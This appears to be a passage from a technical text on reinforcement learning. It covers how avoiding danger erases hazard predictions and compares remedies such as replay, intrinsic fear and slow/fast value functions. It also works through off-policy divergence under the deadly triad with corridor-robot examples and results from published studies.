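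Other researchers reran the tandem design on Atari in *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022), using two optimisers, the rules that turn errors into weight changes. The passive agent again tended to do worse, and its internal features collapsed to a lower rank, meaning that fewer of them carried independent information.

Learning a model of the world doesn't always solve this problem, even though the way the world responds to an action doesn't depend on who took it. In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested DreamerV3, which trains its policy inside such a model, on 31 tasks with three runs each. Passive agents, which learned from the active agent's data, usually did worse than the active agent, including some that had all of its data from the start. In a simple maze, the active agent's final route passed through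 places with a median of 650 visits in the data, compared with 54.5 and 37 for two passive agents. The passive agents' policies had therefore led them to places where their models had little training data. Giving passive agents the active agent's world model reduced the gap on some tasks but didn't remove it, so their policies also contributed to the gap.

Training only on the later, more skilled half of the data made the passive agents worse. Data from an agent that only explored helped, but on hard tasks a mixture of exploration and ordinary practice worked better. By the same logic, it would be risky to train a collision predictor for the corridor on logs from robots that never collide.

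Small amounts of the learner's own experience helped in both studies. In Ostrovski and colleagues' experiments, using 10% to 20% of this data greatly reduced the gap, and an equal mixture closed it. Chen and colleagues found that about 10% was generally enough. An adaptive version collected more data only when the model's error on the agent's own test runs was at least 1.35 times its error on stored data. This version did about as well with an average of 5.67%, but the check required regular test runs in the environment.

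An agent that overestimates the reward from an action will try it, get less than it expected and correct the estimate. An agent that overestimates the danger of an action avoids it, so its ordinary behaviour produces no data to correct the estimate. For example, a robot that avoids walls will bump into one if it wrongly predicts that the corridor is clear, and the bump will correct the prediction. But if it wrongly predicts that a wall is still there, it has to drive forward despite the prediction to find out.

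## Protecting old predictions from new updates

When states share weights, the prediction for a wall the robot avoids can fade while the robot is somewhere else.

Suppose the corridor robot also uses a second corridor, with no wall at the end. The robot's first feature is now 1 in any corridor, and its second is 1 only when a wall is one step ahead, so x(near) = (1, 1) and x(safe) = (1, 0). Driving through the safe corridor ends the episode with C = 0. The weights start at zero, with α = 0.5. One bump produces an error of 1 and moves the weights to (0.5, 0.5), so V(near) = 1, which is correct. V(safe) also rises to 0.5, although its true value is 0.

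From then on, the reflex turns the robot away from the wall, so the robot drives only through the safe corridor. Each trip halves the first weight, and V(near) falls to 0.75, then 0.625, and gradually approaches 0.5. If the reflex has a threshold of 0.6, it stops working after three trips.

The robot made no update in the near cell during this time. When the robot turns in the near cell, the importance ratio is zero, which cancels the update. But in the safe corridor the robot drives forward, as the target policy would, so the ratio is 1 and the update has its full effect.

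In general, an update in state B with TD error δ changes the linear prediction for state A by

αδ x(A)·x(B)

Interference therefore needs both overlapping features and an error in the other state. At weights (0, 1), both predictions are correct, so further safe trips change nothing. The robot would have approached those weights if bumps and safe trips had kept alternating, but its own avoidance put all the bumps before all the safe trips.

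### Catastrophes that leave the replay buffer

Deep networks usually learn from a replay buffer, a store of past steps from which the learner draws random batches. This mixes old and new experience, but when the buffer is full, each new step replaces the oldest one. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018; first released in 2016) describes how this can lead to forgetting. As an agent learns to avoid a catastrophe, its buffer fills with safe steps. Once the last catastrophe has dropped out, the agent no longer trains on any examples of what to avoid. It has another catastrophe, learns to avoid it again, and the cycle repeats. The title refers to Sisyphus, who in Greek myth has to push the same boulder uphill forever.

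A large penalty for each catastrophe doesn't help, because the penalty is lost when its step is dropped from the buffer. Keeping every step doesn't remove the problem either. If 100 catastrophes happen in the first 10,000 steps and none happen later, they fall from 1% of the data to 0.001% after ten million steps.

Lipton and colleagues built a very simple task, Adventure Seeker, to show the effect. A player stands on a hill at position s, between 0 and 1, and starts each episode somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75. The player moves left (a = −1) or right (a = +1), and the new position is

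s′ = s + 0.01a + noise

where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. The reward on each step is s, so standing further to the right pays more, but going past either end is a fatal fall. A good policy moves right below some threshold and left above it.

A DQN with 128 hidden units learned to avoid falling quite quickly. With further training, it collapsed to always moving right and kept falling off periodically. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the DQN eventually failed at a constant rate.

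### A separate model of danger

The remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that predicts the probability of a catastrophe within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. After each catastrophe, the states within that radius go into a danger buffer, and the earlier states of the episode go into a safe buffer. Every training batch for the fear model draws half its states from each buffer. Catastrophes are rare enough for the agent to keep all the danger states, and these states still make up half of each batch no matter how long the agent has avoided them.

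The fear model's output F(s′) then lowers the Q-learning target, which Lipton and colleagues write without a discount:

r + max q(s′, a′) − cF(s′)

Here r is the reward and c, the fear factor, sets the size of the penalty. If the next state is itself a catastrophe, the target is r − c. The main network still forgets, but the fear model continues to penalise moves towards danger.

With a radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, every agent on Adventure Seeker stopped falling within 14 runs. Cart-Pole needed a radius of 20, because with a shorter one some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. In the bad runs, the fear model predicted danger only during the last five moves, when it was too late to recover.

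The Atari results are more mixed. When losing a life counted as the catastrophe, intrinsic fear brought more reward and fewer deaths on Asteroids. On Freeway, an ordinary DQN earned no reward in a few thousand episodes, while the version with fear learned quickly. On Seaquest, intrinsic fear raised the reward but left the death rate about the same. Losing lives may have been worth the extra points, in which case remembering the danger was not enough to make the agent avoid death.

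Lipton and colleagues also tried sampling catastrophic states more often when training the ordinary DQN, but this did no better than the DQN alone. They suggest that the agent needs a danger zone as well as examples of the final disaster. The fear model also adds a penalty of up to 40 per step to a game whose rewards are at most 1, so the experiments don't show how much of the gain comes from remembering danger and how much from punishing it more heavily.

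If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in the danger zone, an accurate fear model is guaranteed to reduce the average reward by at most cε. With c = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the reduction is at most 0.005. This guarantee is weak when the best policy has to work close to danger, as when a robot docks against a wall.

F can be much higher than the probability of a collision, which matters to an engineer who wants a collision alarm. Suppose a state accounts for 100 of 1,000 entries in the danger buffer and 1,000 of a million in the safe buffer. A catastrophe followed the state in about 9% of those records, but the state makes up 10% of the danger half of each batch and 0.1% of the safe half, so a well-trained fear model outputs about 0.99. The labels also come from whatever policies the agent was following at the time, not from one fixed target policy.

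The method needs a person or program to label catastrophes after they happen, and the agent must usually suffer a few first. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, instead give the agent a few example sequences of danger to memorise. A memory network compares recent images with the stored sequences and lowers the reward when they are similar. In a simulated street where death gives no negative reward, the agent learned to avoid dying without having to die first. Somebody still has to choose the examples, and changing the threshold for the fear response produced behaviour that the researchers liken to anxiety disorders.

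### Whether a table forgets

Lipton and colleagues attribute forgetting to function approximation and write that a tabular learner never forgets the dynamics it has learned, which is right for action values in an unchanging corridor. But if V(near) is meant to predict the result of always driving forward, plain TD(0) forgets that prediction even in a table.

A changing world creates another difficulty, as Anand and Precup (2023) point out in *Prediction and Control in Continual Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the wall is a door that stays shut for 50 visits and then open for 50, and the robot drives forward every time. With α = 0.1, the prediction falls to about 0.005 by the end of the open period. That update is correct, since the world did change, but the robot has to learn about the door again when it shuts. If the step size instead shrinks so that all visits count equally, the prediction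 is 0.5, which is wrong in both periods. Including whether the door is shut in the state would solve the problem, if the robot could see the door's position.

### How far an update spreads in a network

In a neural network, the gradient ∇V(s), which lists how strongly each weight affects the prediction, takes the place of the features x(s). The product ∇V(A)·∇V(B) measures how much an update in one state moves the prediction for the other. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (Bengio, Pineau and Precup, 2020) counts both helpful and harmful effects as interference. When the product is positive, an update in one state improves the prediction for the other if both predictions need to rise, but worsens it if one needs to rise and the other to fall.

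Researchers compared TD with supervised learning by training networks on three Atari games and measuring how each update changed the TD loss in states up to 30 steps before or after the updated one. In supervised networks, which learned from fixed targets supplied by a trained agent or its recorded returns, updates also reduced the loss in neighbouring states, especially within about ten steps. With Q-learning, where the targets depend on the network's own changing predictions, this benefit was less than a tenth as large and faded over fewer steps. With two of the optimisers, Q-learning updates slightly increased the loss in neighbouring states.

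As λ in TD(λ) approached 1, reducing the reliance on bootstrapping, the gradients of neighbouring states became more alike. Bengio and colleagues suspect that bootstrapped targets give neighbouring states errors of opposite sign, so training gradually pushes the network to treat them separately.

They also compared image classifiers with agents that uncovered an image piece by piece before classifying it. Classifiers with low interference had a small gap between training and test performance. Among the value-learning agents, the relationship was reversed but weaker, which suggests that these agents had memorised their training data. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) likewise reports that TD-trained value networks update much like a lookup table, whereas updating a policy-gradient network changes its policy more in other states.

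Bengio and colleagues measured how updates affect states close in time to the updated one, not states the agent had stopped visiting. So their finding that the network behaves like a table, which would keep its old predictions, is compatible with the forgetting in Adventure Seeker. Small effects also add up. If every update lowers an old prediction by only 0.00001, 100,000 updates lower it by 1. Weak average interference is therefore no evidence that a particular hazard prediction will survive a long deployment.

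### Replaying old experience

We can compare remedies using the two-corridor example. In each case below, the robot first learns V(near) = 1 and then drives only through the safe corridor until the weights settle. The true values are 1 for near and 0 for the safe corridor. The two penalties carry the same weight as the error in the safe corridor.

| Protection | Final weights | V(near) | V(safe) |
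|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Replay a stored bump | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Give each corridor its own feature | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Penalise changes to each weight | (0.25, 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Penalise changes from a frozen copy's V(near) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Freeze all the weights | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |

Replay works here even if bumps are a small part of the data, because the two features can represent both values exactly. Rarer bumps only slow learning. If the features couldn't represent both values, the share of bumps in the buffer would also affect the final predictions.

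The buffer's contents can matter as much as its size. In 2015, Tim de Bruin and colleagues found that training on a robot control task could fail when the stored steps covered too narrow a range of states and actions. Steps far from good behaviour were particularly useful. In 2018 they compared rules for choosing which steps to keep and which to replay, based on age, TD error or how exploratory the action was. No rule worked best everywhere, so they recommended choosing one to suit the control problem.

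For a collision predictor, the simplest rule is to reserve part of the replay buffer for bumps and the steps leading up to them. The learner still needs to correct for the behaviour that produced the stored steps, and for the bias introduced by selecting them by outcome. If a door was shut on half the forward drives but the reserve keeps only the drives that ended in a bump, replay will push the prediction above its true value of 0.5. The reserve should therefore also keep approaches that ended without a bump.

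Stored data can also go out of date. Anand and Precup tested a DQN with a large buffer on two sequences of changing tasks. In one, the rewards for collecting coloured items changed every 150,000 steps. In the other, the agent switched at random among three simple video games. The larger buffer hurt performance because stored steps from earlier tasks made it harder for the agent to adapt to the current one. In the corridor, a stored bump protects the prediction while the wall is there, but delays its correction after the wall is gone.

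### Local features and frozen copies

Giving each corridor its own feature makes x(near)·x(safe) zero, so an update in one state can't change the prediction in the other. Tile coding applies this idea to continuous measurements by dividing them into overlapping grids, so that only nearby states share weights. If no features overlap, however, a robot would have to bump into every wall in a building to learn to predict them all.

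Weight penalties are meant to protect old predictions without changing the features. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a standard method, estimates how important each weight was for earlier learning and penalises changes to the important ones. In the table, V(near) depends only on the sum of the weights, so the first weight could safely fall to 0 if the second rose to 1. Penalising each weight separately discourages this trade-off and produces a compromise that is wrong in both corridors.

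An engineer can protect an old prediction by penalising changes to the prediction itself. The engineer saves a copy of the trained network, stores some inputs from the near cell, and trains the live network to match the copy's predictions on those inputs. This needs no stored outcomes but, like CHAIN's penalty, it preserves wrong predictions as well as right ones.

An engineer can also freeze the hazard predictor completely after training, as in the first robot-arm study. Later updates then can't interfere with it, but it can't learn about new walls or correct old errors, such as the 0.5 for the safe corridor. All the layers that feed into the prediction must be frozen too. When Anand and Precup gave a DQN a separate output layer for each task and told it which task it was facing, it did surprisingly badly. The shared layers kept changing while it trained on one task, so the output layers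 for the other tasks no longer matched the features they received.

### Slow and fast value functions

A compromise is to keep two predictions that change at different speeds. Anand and Precup add a permanent value function, which learns slowly from all the agent's experience, to a transient one, which adapts quickly to current conditions:

V(s) = V_slow(s) + V_fast(s)

After every step, the agent computes the ordinary TD error from the sum of the slow and fast parts, and uses it to update only the fast part. From time to time, it moves the slow part slightly towards the sum in the states it has recently visited, then resets the fast part to zero or shrinks it.

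If the predictions are stored in a table and tasks are drawn at random, the slow part converges to the average of the tasks' true values. For a door that is shut in half the periods, this average is 0.5, so the learner starts each period with an error of 0.5 instead of up to 1. With α = 0.1, the prediction takes 16 bumps to reach 0.9 after the door shuts, compared with 22 if it starts from zero. An engineer can also inspect the slow part to see that a place has been dangerous before.

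In the prediction experiments, the agent followed a fixed random policy while the rewards changed. Ordinary TD became more accurate on the current task and less accurate on the others, while the slow part stayed fairly accurate on all tasks. When the agents chose their own actions, the two-part DQN beat ordinary DQN on both changing sequences, even though each of its two networks had half as many weights.

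None of these tasks tests what happens when avoidance removes the data. In the two-corridor example, if the slow weights start at (0.5, 0.5) and the fast weights at zero, safe trips lower the first fast weight to −0.5, which makes V(safe) correct and V(near) 0.5. The slow part still predicts 1 for the near cell. But if its prediction for the safe corridor then moves a tenth of the way towards the sum of the slow and fast predictions, its near prediction falls to 0.95, and after ten such rounds it is 0.67. It approaches 0.5 as the unprotected prediction does, but more slowly. The method helps if the robot meets the wall again before the slow part has lost its old prediction.

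*Permanent and Transient Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Anand and Precup, 2026) gives the two parts different features. The method was first tested on a chain of 20 states whose values combined a fixed pattern with one that changed between tasks. When the slow part had only the feature for the fixed pattern, its error on other tasks fell almost to zero after one task. When it had both features, it kept learning details of the latest task, and its error continued to oscillate.

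For larger problems, the slow part is a neural network and the fast part is a set of tables. The learner turns each observation into a list of what is where, then hashes the list so that similar lists tend to land in the same bin. Each bin has several slots for individual observations. A prediction comes mostly from the observation's own slot, with a contribution from the others in its bin, and an update changes the same slots in the same proportions. Old entries can survive for a long time if later observations fall into other bins. But when a bin is full, the learner discards the least recently used entry, so the entry for a hazard the robot avoids could be among the first discarded.

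On Craftax-Classic, a survival game with 22 achievements, this system reached a return of 15 within 150 million steps, while PQN, a strong value-learning method, needed more than 200 million. Adding EWC to PQN made little difference. Replacing the slots with an ordinary hash table, in which unrelated observations can share an entry, made performance decline over time. Because the experiments measured reward, they show more directly that local storage helps a learner adapt quickly than that it helps the learner remember states it avoids.

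### Learning without a replay buffer

Until recently, deep networks often failed when they learned from each step once and then discarded it. Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, get good results this way by controlling how much each update changes the prediction. In the simplest version, the step size is

α = η / ‖∇V(s)‖²

where the bottom line is the squared length of the gradient. To a first approximation, each update then removes a fixed fraction η of the current TD error, however sensitive the network is in that state. On simulated robots and Atari games, the methods often performed about as well as ones with replay buffers. A single update of SAC, a common replay-based method, took more than 100 times as much computation.

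An update that changes the current state's value by a controlled amount can still change another state's value much more. Suppose the safe corridor's features are (0.1, 0) instead of (1, 0), and η = 0.5. The step size is then 0.5/0.01 = 50. If a stray sensor reading causes an error of 0.1, V(safe) changes by 0.05, as intended, but the first weight changes by 0.5, and so does V(near). Sharifnassab and colleagues warn of this effect and describe a safeguard, which did not improve results on their benchmarks. Their results show that a learner can do well without a replay buffer, but they don't show whether it retains its predictions for states it avoids, because the team measured only scores and prediction errors in states the current policy visits.

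### Forgetting in language models

Several studies from 2025 found that on-policy reinforcement learning makes language models forget less, but they studied a different kind of forgetting from the corridor robot's. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared models trained on a new task by rewarding their own answers with models trained by supervised learning from fixed answers. When both reached the same level on the new task, the rewarded models had lost much less of their older skills. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a similar advantage. The explanation is that a model learning from its own answers tends to stay close to its original behaviour. In this work, the designer supplied the new task, and the models lost skills that neither training method practised. The corridor robot loses a prediction about a fixed way of behaving because its own avoidance changes the data.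 *RL's Razor* also compared on-policy learning with supervised imitation, not with online off-policy algorithms such as TD with importance ratios, so its result gives no reason to learn a collision warning on-policy.

Work from 2026 limits the finding even for language models. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on five recent reasoning tasks in turn, and standard reinforcement learning still caused substantial forgetting. Penalising changes in behaviour on the current task didn't prevent it, just as holding V(safe) steady in the corridor would not guarantee that V(near) stayed steady. Their analysis shows that the penalty has to apply to inputs from the old tasks. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) compares ways of training one model to imitate another. With one common training objective, lowering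 the learning rate prevented most of the forgetting, and at the same learning rate the off-policy version usually forgot less than the on-policy one.

*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) describes a closer parallel to the robot. The set of questions stays fixed, but the model's changing behaviour still alters what it learns from. The training method samples several answers to each question and favours those that score above the group's average. A question whose answers are all right or all wrong produces no learning signal. Once the model has mastered a question, that question therefore stops contributing to training, and later updates can damage the model's ability to answer it.

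To isolate this effect, Shen and colleagues saved the successful answers from reinforcement learning runs and used supervised learning to train fresh copies of the original models on them. They trained one copy on the answers in their original order and another on the same answers shuffled. They measured forgetting as the gap between a model's best accuracy so far on each question and its current accuracy, averaged over questions. The original order caused more forgetting in all six combinations of model and subject. For one model learning to program, the gap was 12.4 percentage points in the original order and 4.3 when shuffled. The data were the same, so the order must have caused the difference, as it did in the two corridors.

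A learner can replay past data alongside new data. Adding an equal number of earlier successes to each batch reduced forgetting in all six cases, by 0.8 to 6.9 points. Accuracy on a single attempt rose in three cases and fell in three, while the chance of getting at least one right answer in 64 attempts rose in all six. Replay also reduced forgetting when Shen and colleagues added it to reinforcement learning itself, and final accuracy was similar or better. Their stored answers stay correct because the rules for checking them never change, whereas a robot's stored records of bumping into a wall become misleading if somebody moves the wall.

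## Why off-policy updates can diverge after behaviour changes

In the two-corridor example, shared weights made an old prediction fade. With different features, the same kind of change in behaviour can make a prediction grow without limit, even if every importance ratio is correct.

### A change in one cell

Suppose the corridor robot has a single feature, the width of the wall in its camera image, which doubles when the distance halves. The feature is 1 in the far cell and 2 in the near cell, so with one weight w the predictions are V(far) = w and V(near) = 2w. The target policy is to always drive forward, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the step size α is 0.1. The true values are still 0.9 for the far cell and 1 for the near cell, and no single w gives both.

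During training the robot drives into the wall in every episode and applies the updates for both cells together at the end. In the far cell the error is 0.9 × 2w − w = 0.8w, which pushes w up. In the near cell the error is 1 − 2w, and the feature of 2 doubles its effect on w. The total change per episode is

α[0.8w + 2(1 − 2w)]

which is zero at w = 0.625. Starting from zero, w reaches 0.612 after ten episodes and then settles. The predictions of 0.625 and 1.25 are a rough fit, but a stable one. Neither error is zero at that point. The far cell keeps pushing w up, and the near cell keeps pushing it down by the same amount.

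An engineer now switches on a reflex that makes the robot turn in the near cell. Every importance ratio there is 0, so updates in that cell no longer lower w. The robot still drives forward in the far cell, where the ratio is 1 and the target is 0.9 × 2w. Each visit therefore raises w by 8%, which also raises V(near) and with it the far cell's next target.

| Visits after the change | V(far) | V(near) |
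|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.625 | 1.25 |
| 7 | 1.07 | 2.14 |
| 20 | 2.91 | 5.83 |
| 50 | 29.3 | 58.6 |
| 100 | 1,375 | 2,750 |

The wall, the target policy and the learning rule are the same as in training, and only the robot's behaviour in the near cell is different. A smaller step size slows the growth but can't stop it. With α = 0.01, w doubles every 87 visits instead of every nine.

The outcome changes if the reflex can also fire in the far cell, with a threshold of 1. The seventh visit takes V(far) past the threshold, and from then on the robot turns in the far cell too. Both cells now have a ratio of 0, so the predictions stay at 1.07 and 2.14. An engineer would see steady predictions and no collisions. The only visible sign of trouble is that both values are above 1, which can't be correct for an event that happens at most once per episode.

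This growth happens only when the two cells share a weight (function approximation), the far cell's target comes from the learner's own prediction (bootstrapping), and the data come from behaviour that differs from the target policy (off-policy learning). In their textbook, Sutton and Barto call this combination the deadly triad.

### The matrix that decides stability

The same balance of pushes can be written for any number of states and weights. Let each row of X hold the features of one state, let P hold the probabilities of moving between states under the target policy, and let c hold the expected cumulants. D is a diagonal matrix that records how much weight the updates give each state. The average update is then

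α(b − Aw), with A = XᵀD(I − γP)X and b = XᵀDc

*A Convergent Off-Policy Temporal Difference Algorithm* (Diddigi, Kamanchi and Bhatnagar, 2019) gives A for both on-policy and off-policy learning. In on-policy learning, D and P come from the same policy. In off-policy learning, importance ratios make P match the target policy, but D still reflects the states the behaviour policy visits.

In the corridor, A is a single number. Each update in the far cell contributes 1 × (1 − 0.9 × 2) = −0.8, and each update in the near cell contributes 2 × 2 = 4. During training these add up to 3.2, and b is 2, so w settles at 2/3.2 = 0.625. Once updates in the near cell stop, A is −0.8. The updates move w towards its resting point when A is positive and away from it when A is negative. With many weights, the corresponding condition for stability is that A is positive definite, meaning that wᵀAw is above zero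 for every nonzero w.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, showed that on-policy weighting guarantees this. Let y(s) be the prediction that some weights w give for state s, let ȳ(s) be its average over the next states under the target policy, and let d(s) be the entry for s in D. Then

wᵀAw = Σ d(s)y(s)² − γ Σ d(s)y(s)ȳ(s)

The proof has to show that the second sum can't outweigh the first. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so Σ d(s)ȳ(s)² is at most the total of y(s′)² over all arrivals in next states s′. A learner that follows the target policy updates each state at least as often as it arrives there, so that total is at most Σ d(s)y(s)². The sum of the products y(s)ȳ(s) can't exceed this limit either, which gives

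wᵀAw ≥ (1 − γ) Σ d(s)y(s)²

The right-hand side is above zero unless some features are redundant.

The step about arrivals does not hold in off-policy learning. In the corridor, every update in the far cell uses the prediction for the near cell, but the robot with the reflex never updates that prediction.

### What the 1997 paper proved

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that TD(λ) converges with probability 1 when it learns linear predictions from one continuous run of a fixed policy, with step sizes that shrink on a suitable schedule. Its error is then at most (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ) times the smallest error the features allow, with each state weighted by how often the policy visits it. For TD(0) with γ = 0.9 that factor is 10, and a footnote tightens it to about 2.3. In the corridor, the on-policy answer of 0.625 has an error only about 4% above the minimum, well below the bound.

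One of the paper's two warnings is that whenever a learner draws states in proportions other than the policy's own, there is some chain of states and some set of linear features on which TD(0) diverges. This is a worst case, so it doesn't mean that off-policy learning usually diverges.

TD learning can also diverge on-policy when the predictions are nonlinear. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy give an example with three states, no costs and a single weight. The correct prediction for every state is zero, but as the weight grows, the three predictions trace a spiral away from zero. The TD target for any point on the spiral is closer to zero, but it is also rotated, so the nearest point on the spiral to that target lies further out. Each update therefore makes the predictions worse. They call this function "somewhat contrived" and leave open whether neural networks can behave the same way.

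Later summaries sometimes state these results imprecisely. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, credits the paper with showing divergence for off-policy learning with nonlinear approximators, which merges the two warnings into one. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, treats any two ingredients of the triad as safe together, but the spiral diverges with only function approximation and bootstrapping. The narrower safe combination is on-policy data, linear predictions and a fixed policy. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy say that their analysis does not cover a learner that keeps changing its policy in response to its own estimates, unless the policy eventually settles.

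### Baird's counterexample

A counterexample that Leemon Baird published in 1995 shows that updates can diverge even when the features can represent the true values, which the corridor's single feature can't. The version in Sutton and Barto's textbook has six upper states and one lower state. One action leads to the lower state, and the other leads to a random upper state. γ is 0.99, and all rewards are zero, so every true value is zero.

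The target policy always takes the action that leads to the lower state, so it would stay there forever. The behaviour policy takes that action only one time in seven, which spreads the visits evenly over all seven states. The value estimates use eight weights. Each upper state has its own weight wᵢ and an estimated value of 2wᵢ + w₈, while the lower state has an estimated value of w₇ + 2w₈. Setting all the weights to zero gives exactly the right values.

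The textbook starts with w₇ = 10 and every other weight at 1, which gives each upper state a value of 3 and the lower state a value of 12. The target for every state is 0.99 × 12 = 11.88. The error is 8.88 in each upper state, which raises the shared weight w₈, and −0.12 in the lower state, which barely lowers it. The behaviour policy visits six upper states for every visit to the lower one, so w₈ rises overall, which raises the lower state's value and therefore the target for every state. The weights grow without limit, even if the learner uses exact average updates with no sampling noise.

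Under the target policy, the learner would stay in the lower state after the first step. Every update there would lower the value slightly, and nothing would raise it again.

The corridor's features are adapted from an even smaller example by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. It has two states, with estimated values w and 2w, and all its rewards are zero. Updating only the first state changes w in proportion to (2γ − 1)w, so any nonzero starting weight grows in magnitude if γ is above 0.5.

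### Removing one ingredient

The cases below use the corridor to show what happens without each part of the triad. In each one, the engineer fully trains the robot, then switches on the reflex in the near cell.

| Learning method | After the reflex is on | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| All three ingredients | w grows by 8% per visit | The prediction becomes useless |
| One table entry per cell | V(far) stays at 0.9 and V(near) at 1 | Nothing learned in one state helps in another |
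| Complete returns, no bootstrapping | w stays at 0.58 | The robot learns only from episodes that match the target policy to the end |
| On-policy data | w shrinks by about a third per episode | The robot loses the warning |

A table is safe because raising V(far) can't raise V(near). *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that corrected tabular updates therefore stay stable whatever mix of states the learner visits. In the 1990s Geoffrey Gordon proposed a compromise using approximators that predict only by averaging stored values, which can't exaggerate differences between states. But *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015) objects that this seems to require storing many of the training examples, which defeats much of the purpose of a compact set of weights.

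Adding features can also stop the growth without making the prediction right. The earlier corridor robot had two features, with x(far) = (1, 0) and x(near) = (1, 1). At the trained weights (0.9, 0.1), the far cell's error is zero, so the weights stay the same after the reflex comes on. But if the engineer switches the reflex on after only two training episodes, the weights start at (0.6, 0.4). The far cell's updates then change only the first weight, which climbs towards 3.6, where V(far) = 0.9 × V(near). The predictions approach 3.6 for the far cell and 4.0 for the near cell.

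Using complete returns removes the feedback, because the target no longer contains w. The weight then settles at the best fit for the mixture of states in the data. But for the off-policy robot, a return from the far cell counts only if the robot also drove forward in the near cell. That never happens with the reflex on, so the robot learns nothing more. In longer tasks, the products of ratios make the returns that still count noisy. Summing rewards over several observed steps before bootstrapping is a compromise between one-step updates and complete returns.

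With on-policy learning, updates in the near cell push w down again, but their target is now 0 because the robot turns. After ten episodes, w is about 0.013, so the learner is stable but no longer gives the warning.

Other algorithms keep all three ingredients but change the update. For example, in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021) prove convergence for linear methods that combine a slowly changing copy of the weights with a penalty on large weights.

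### Settling on the wrong answer

An update can converge and still give badly wrong predictions. Suppose the one-weight robot now explores by driving forward in the far cell with probability ε, and whenever it does, it continues into the wall. This behaviour covers the target policy. In the far cell, a ratio of 1/ε makes up for the rare forward drives, so that cell keeps its full weight on average. But the robot reaches the near cell in only a fraction ε of episodes, and no ratio in the one-step update corrects for that. The matrix becomes A = 4ε − 0.8, with b = 2ε.

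| ε | w after learning | V(near) | Best-fitting w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | 1.25 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.67 | 0.63 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 5 | 0.70 |
| 0.21 | 10.5 | 21 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 or less | grows without limit | grows without limit | 0.72 to 0.9 |

As ε falls towards 0.2, the best-fitting weight changes little, but the learned weight gets worse, and below 0.2 it diverges. At ε = 0.21, the learned weight still settles, but its prediction is 21 times too high, so an engineer who checked only that the weight had settled would miss the error.

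Kolter (2011) showed in *The Fixed Points of Off-Policy TD* that such errors have no upper limit, even when the features are almost perfect. In the example, each of two states leads to either state with equal probability. The true values are 1 and 1.05, and γ is 0.99. The single feature is 1 in the first state and 1.051 in the second, so w = 1 is nearly exact. On-policy, half the updates fall in each state, and TD settles at w = 0.998. If 70% of the updates fall in the first state, Kolter's formula gives w = 1.31, and at 71% it gives 3.68. Slightly above that share, A reaches zero and w becomes infinite.

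Kolter also identifies a set of state distributions for which the error is bounded, although the bound loosens as the distribution moves away from the on-policy one. A distribution is in this set if averaging the predictions over next states, then refitting them with the available features, never makes them larger overall. In the corridor, this holds when ε is at least 0.25, which excludes the row with V(near) = 21 but still permits V(near) = 5.

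Guaranteed convergence would not help the robot that always turns in the near cell either. Its new data give A = −0.8 and b = 0, so the average update is zero only at w = 0. An algorithm that reliably converged to this point using only the new data would stop the prediction from growing, but it would drive the prediction to zero and so erase what the robot had learned.

### How often deep Q-networks diverge

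These examples are small and deliberately awkward. DQN also combines all three ingredients, yet it learned to play many Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) trained variants of DQN on 57 of these games to find out how often the triad causes problems in practice.

The researchers varied bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy data by degrees. The bootstrapped target summed the rewards over 1, 3 or 10 steps before adding a learned value, and the networks used for function approximation came in four sizes. To make the data more off-policy, the researchers replayed steps with large TD errors more often, varying how strongly they favoured those steps and whether they corrected for the altered sampling.

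They also compared four ways of calculating the learned value in the target, using double Q-learning, a target network, both, or neither. Ordinary Q-learning takes the highest action value from the network it is training, which tends to select values that are too high by chance. Double Q-learning reduces this bias by choosing the action with one network and valuing it with another. A target network, a copy refreshed only every 10,000 frames, keeps an update from immediately changing its own target.

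Together these choices made 336 settings. Each ran three times on every game, for about 20 million frames. Rewards were between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in magnitude. Van Hasselt and colleagues used the term "soft divergence" for estimates beyond that limit.

No run diverged without bound, but soft divergence was common. It occurred in 61% of runs with ordinary Q-learning and in 33% of those that corrected only the selection bias. The versions with a target network were the most stable, and the one that also corrected the selection bias showed soft divergence in roughly 10% of runs.

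| Comparison, for ordinary Q-learning | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|
| Bootstrapping after 1 step | 94% |
| Bootstrapping after 10 steps | 21% |
| Small networks | 53% |
| Larger networks | 67% |
| Uniform replay | 52% |
| Strongest prioritisation of large errors | 77% |

The results for bootstrapping and replay match the theory's predictions. Larger networks diverged more often, although van Hasselt and colleagues had expected them to behave more like tables. They still produced the best scores. Prioritised replay raised the rate of soft divergence from 2% to 23% even in the most stable method.

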